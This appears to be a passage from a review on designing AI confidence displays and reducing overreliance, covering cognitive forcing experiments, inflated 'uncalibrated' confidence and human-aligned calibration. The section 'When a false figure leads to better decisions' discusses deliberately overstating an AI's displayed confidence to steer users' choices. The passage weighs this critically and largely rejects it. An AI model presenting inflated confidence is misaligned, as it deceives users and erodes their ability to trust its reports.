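Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) report in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* that an earlier version of triggered assessment improved a simulated robot's own choices between three delivery points. The robot completed more deliveries with triggered assessments than with a single assessment at the start when obstacles moved during the journey, but the two methods did equally well when the obstacles stayed still.

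There is much less evidence on how people respond to such reports. In the live demonstration, a box blocked the robot's path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered it around the box. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. This worked as intended in ten runs, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly what the labels meant.

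Fewer messages can at least make a system less annoying. Hamid, Li and Liang (*When2Talk*, 2026) gave 41 people simulated rides in a fully automated car. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective policy much less intrusive and trusted the car equally under both. However, they never had to take over. In a car that sometimes needs its driver to do so, silence could lead the driver to relax just before a failure.

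### Making people think before they see the answer

A well-timed assurance still fails if users accept the answer without thinking. Designers can force some thought, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do it: making people decide for themselves before they saw the system's advice, making them wait 30 seconds for it, and making them press a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four and explained its suggestions.

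When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people with one of the three forcing methods. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent with these methods, still well below the 49 percent for people with no AI.

Overall accuracy barely changed (56 against 57 percent). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that people with the forcing methods did roughly five points worse when the AI was right. The methods seem to have made people better at catching errors, but also more sceptical in general.

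People also found the forcing methods more complex, and they tended to give less favorable ratings to the designs with which they best resisted wrong advice. But average trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the forcing methods and immediate advice. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly from one another either, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

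The benefit may also depend on the person. With the forcing methods, everyone got better at finding the right ingredient to remove, but when participants also had to choose the best replacement, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly.

Later tests with language models are less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written, some with deliberate errors. People who had to identify the assumptions behind a plan missed fewer errors than people who had to consider what would happen if a step changed, although participants considered the second kind of question more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no such questions, so the experiment offers little evidence that either kind reduces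 overreliance.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors should work through a case before consulting an AI, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who worked through the case first scored 82 percent, and those who could use the AI from the start scored 85 percent. That difference was not significant, but doctors who used the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. Both groups scored higher than doctors using only conventional resources, who scored 75 percent.

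The AI alone scored nearly 90 percent, which may explain this result. Deciding first protects people from wrong advice, but it can also lead them to keep a wrong answer when the advice is right. In this trial, the doctors also pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and judging by the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced its supposedly independent analysis. A designer could avoid that by withholding the user's answer from the AI until it has produced its own.

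### When a false figure leads to better decisions

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, went further and changed the displayed confidence itself. People gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. The researchers used thousands of these interactions to train a model to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and, if so, how far they would move towards it. They then used the model to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers.

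The best display overstated the AI's confidence, even though the original confidence was well calibrated. This improved people's final answers in tests on four tasks involving images, text and tables of data. The researchers measured the improvement by how confident people were in their answers as well as how many were correct.

An invented example shows how a false figure can help. A system is 65 percent confident in half of its answers and 80 percent confident in the rest, and both figures are accurate. Its users get 70 percent of the tasks right themselves and follow the system only when they think it will do better. Some users read the figures literally. Others discount them as if taking the square root of the odds, so they read 4 to 1 (80 percent) as 2 to 1 (67 percent). An altered display shows 78 and 94 percent, which these users read as 65 and 80 percent.

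| User | Display | Reads the figures as | Follows | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | True (65%, 80%) | 58%, 67% | Neither | 70% |
| Discounts | Altered (78%, 94%) | 65%, 80% | The higher | 75% |
| Literal | True (65%, 80%) | 65%, 80% | The higher | 75% |
| Literal | Altered (78%, 94%) | 78%, 94% | Both | 72.5% |

The argument for the altered display is that people use confidence figures to make decisions, and the discounting user makes better decisions with the altered figure. Her beliefs are also more accurate. When an answer is 80 percent likely to be right, the true figure leads her to believe it is 67 percent likely, while the false figure leads her to believe 80 percent. If an assurance should match trust to performance, the false figure does this better for her.

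But the literal user does worse, through no fault of his own, because he takes the altered display at face value. If half the users are of each kind, the altered display raises average accuracy from 72.5 to 73.75 percent, so it would look like a success in a test that reported only averages. A system could try to learn which kind of user it has, but then two colleagues would see different figures for the same answer and couldn't compare them.

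The alteration could also go out of date. People can learn from feedback to correct for a misleading display, and a user who discounts true figures might learn to take them literally. If the display then inflated the figures, she would follow too many answers. If users found out about the inflation and lost trust in the answers as well as the figures, they would do every task themselves and get 70 percent right, which is worse than the average with the true display.

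Inflating the system's displayed confidence helped in these tests, but sellers would also want to do it to increase sales, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is doing it for its users' benefit. For a product that people use repeatedly, these objections seem to outweigh a small average gain, especially if an accurate display could achieve much of the same benefit.

### Confidence that takes account of the user's own

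Ordinary calibration can be inadequate even when a user reads every figure correctly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, explain that users combine the AI's confidence with their own, which can produce strange results.

Suppose an AI uses scans to estimate that 100 patients each have a 30 percent chance of a disease and another 100 each have a 60 percent chance. Both estimates are accurate on average. A doctor also examines each patient and is either worried or not.

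| AI's estimate | Doctor worried | Doctor not worried | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 of 25 ill (80%) | 10 of 75 ill (13%) | 30 of 100 |
| 60% | 52 of 80 ill (65%) | 8 of 20 ill (40%) | 60 of 100 |

Among patients the doctor is worried about, those to whom the AI gives the lower estimate are more likely to be ill. This could happen if the higher estimate comes from a shadow on the scan that the doctor can also see, so her worry adds little information. If she is worried about a patient whose scan looks clear, she has probably noticed something the AI cannot detect.

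If the treatment is dangerous and worth giving only when the chance of disease is above 70 percent, she should treat the worrying patients whose risk the AI estimates at 30 percent but not those it puts at 60 percent. She is unlikely to discover this rule, because treating only the patients the AI considers at lower risk seems absurd.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence human-aligned if, roughly, the true chance of the outcome never falls when the AI's confidence or the user's own confidence rises. They proved that a user can then decide optimally with a rule that gives a prediction more weight as the AI's confidence rises. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means making the AI's figures accurate at each level of the user's confidence. A worried doctor would then see 80 percent instead of 30 for one group, and 65 percent instead of 60 for the other.

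These figures are true, unlike Vodrahalli's inflated ones. They take more information into account, and the company could explain openly how it produced them. However, the doctor has to state her view before she sees the figure, which again takes effort and may anchor her to her first judgment. She also has to know that the 80 percent already includes her worry, or she may count it twice.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025), the same researchers tested the idea with 703 people playing an online card game. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own, and adjusting the AI's confidence by multicalibration improved their decisions. A card game has known odds and plenty of past rounds to learn from, but a hospital would need enough cases at every combination of the doctor's confidence and the AI's, and might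 have to start again when it hired new doctors.

### Keeping the figure true and changing the format

A simpler option is to keep the number the same and present it differently. Instead of showing 94 percent to the discounting user in the earlier example, the display could read "Right on 80 of 100 tasks like this; you get about 70 right", which makes the comparison for her. The literal user would reach the same decision as before.

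The drone experiment gives some support for this. The written message changed far more choices than the accurate reliability indicator did alone, without any change to the indicator. But a new format does not always help. In the large screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, switching between percentages and verbal labels made little difference to people's trust in chatbot answers.

A display's format can also mislead, even when the number is true. Flashing red beside "80 percent" could frighten people away from a system that does better than they do. One reasonable test is whether the display would still work if users knew why the designer had chosen it. A secretly inflated percentage fails this test, while an accurate comparison with the user's own record passes. That comparison requires data on how well the user would do alone, which a chatbot answering a stranger's question usually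 doesn't have.
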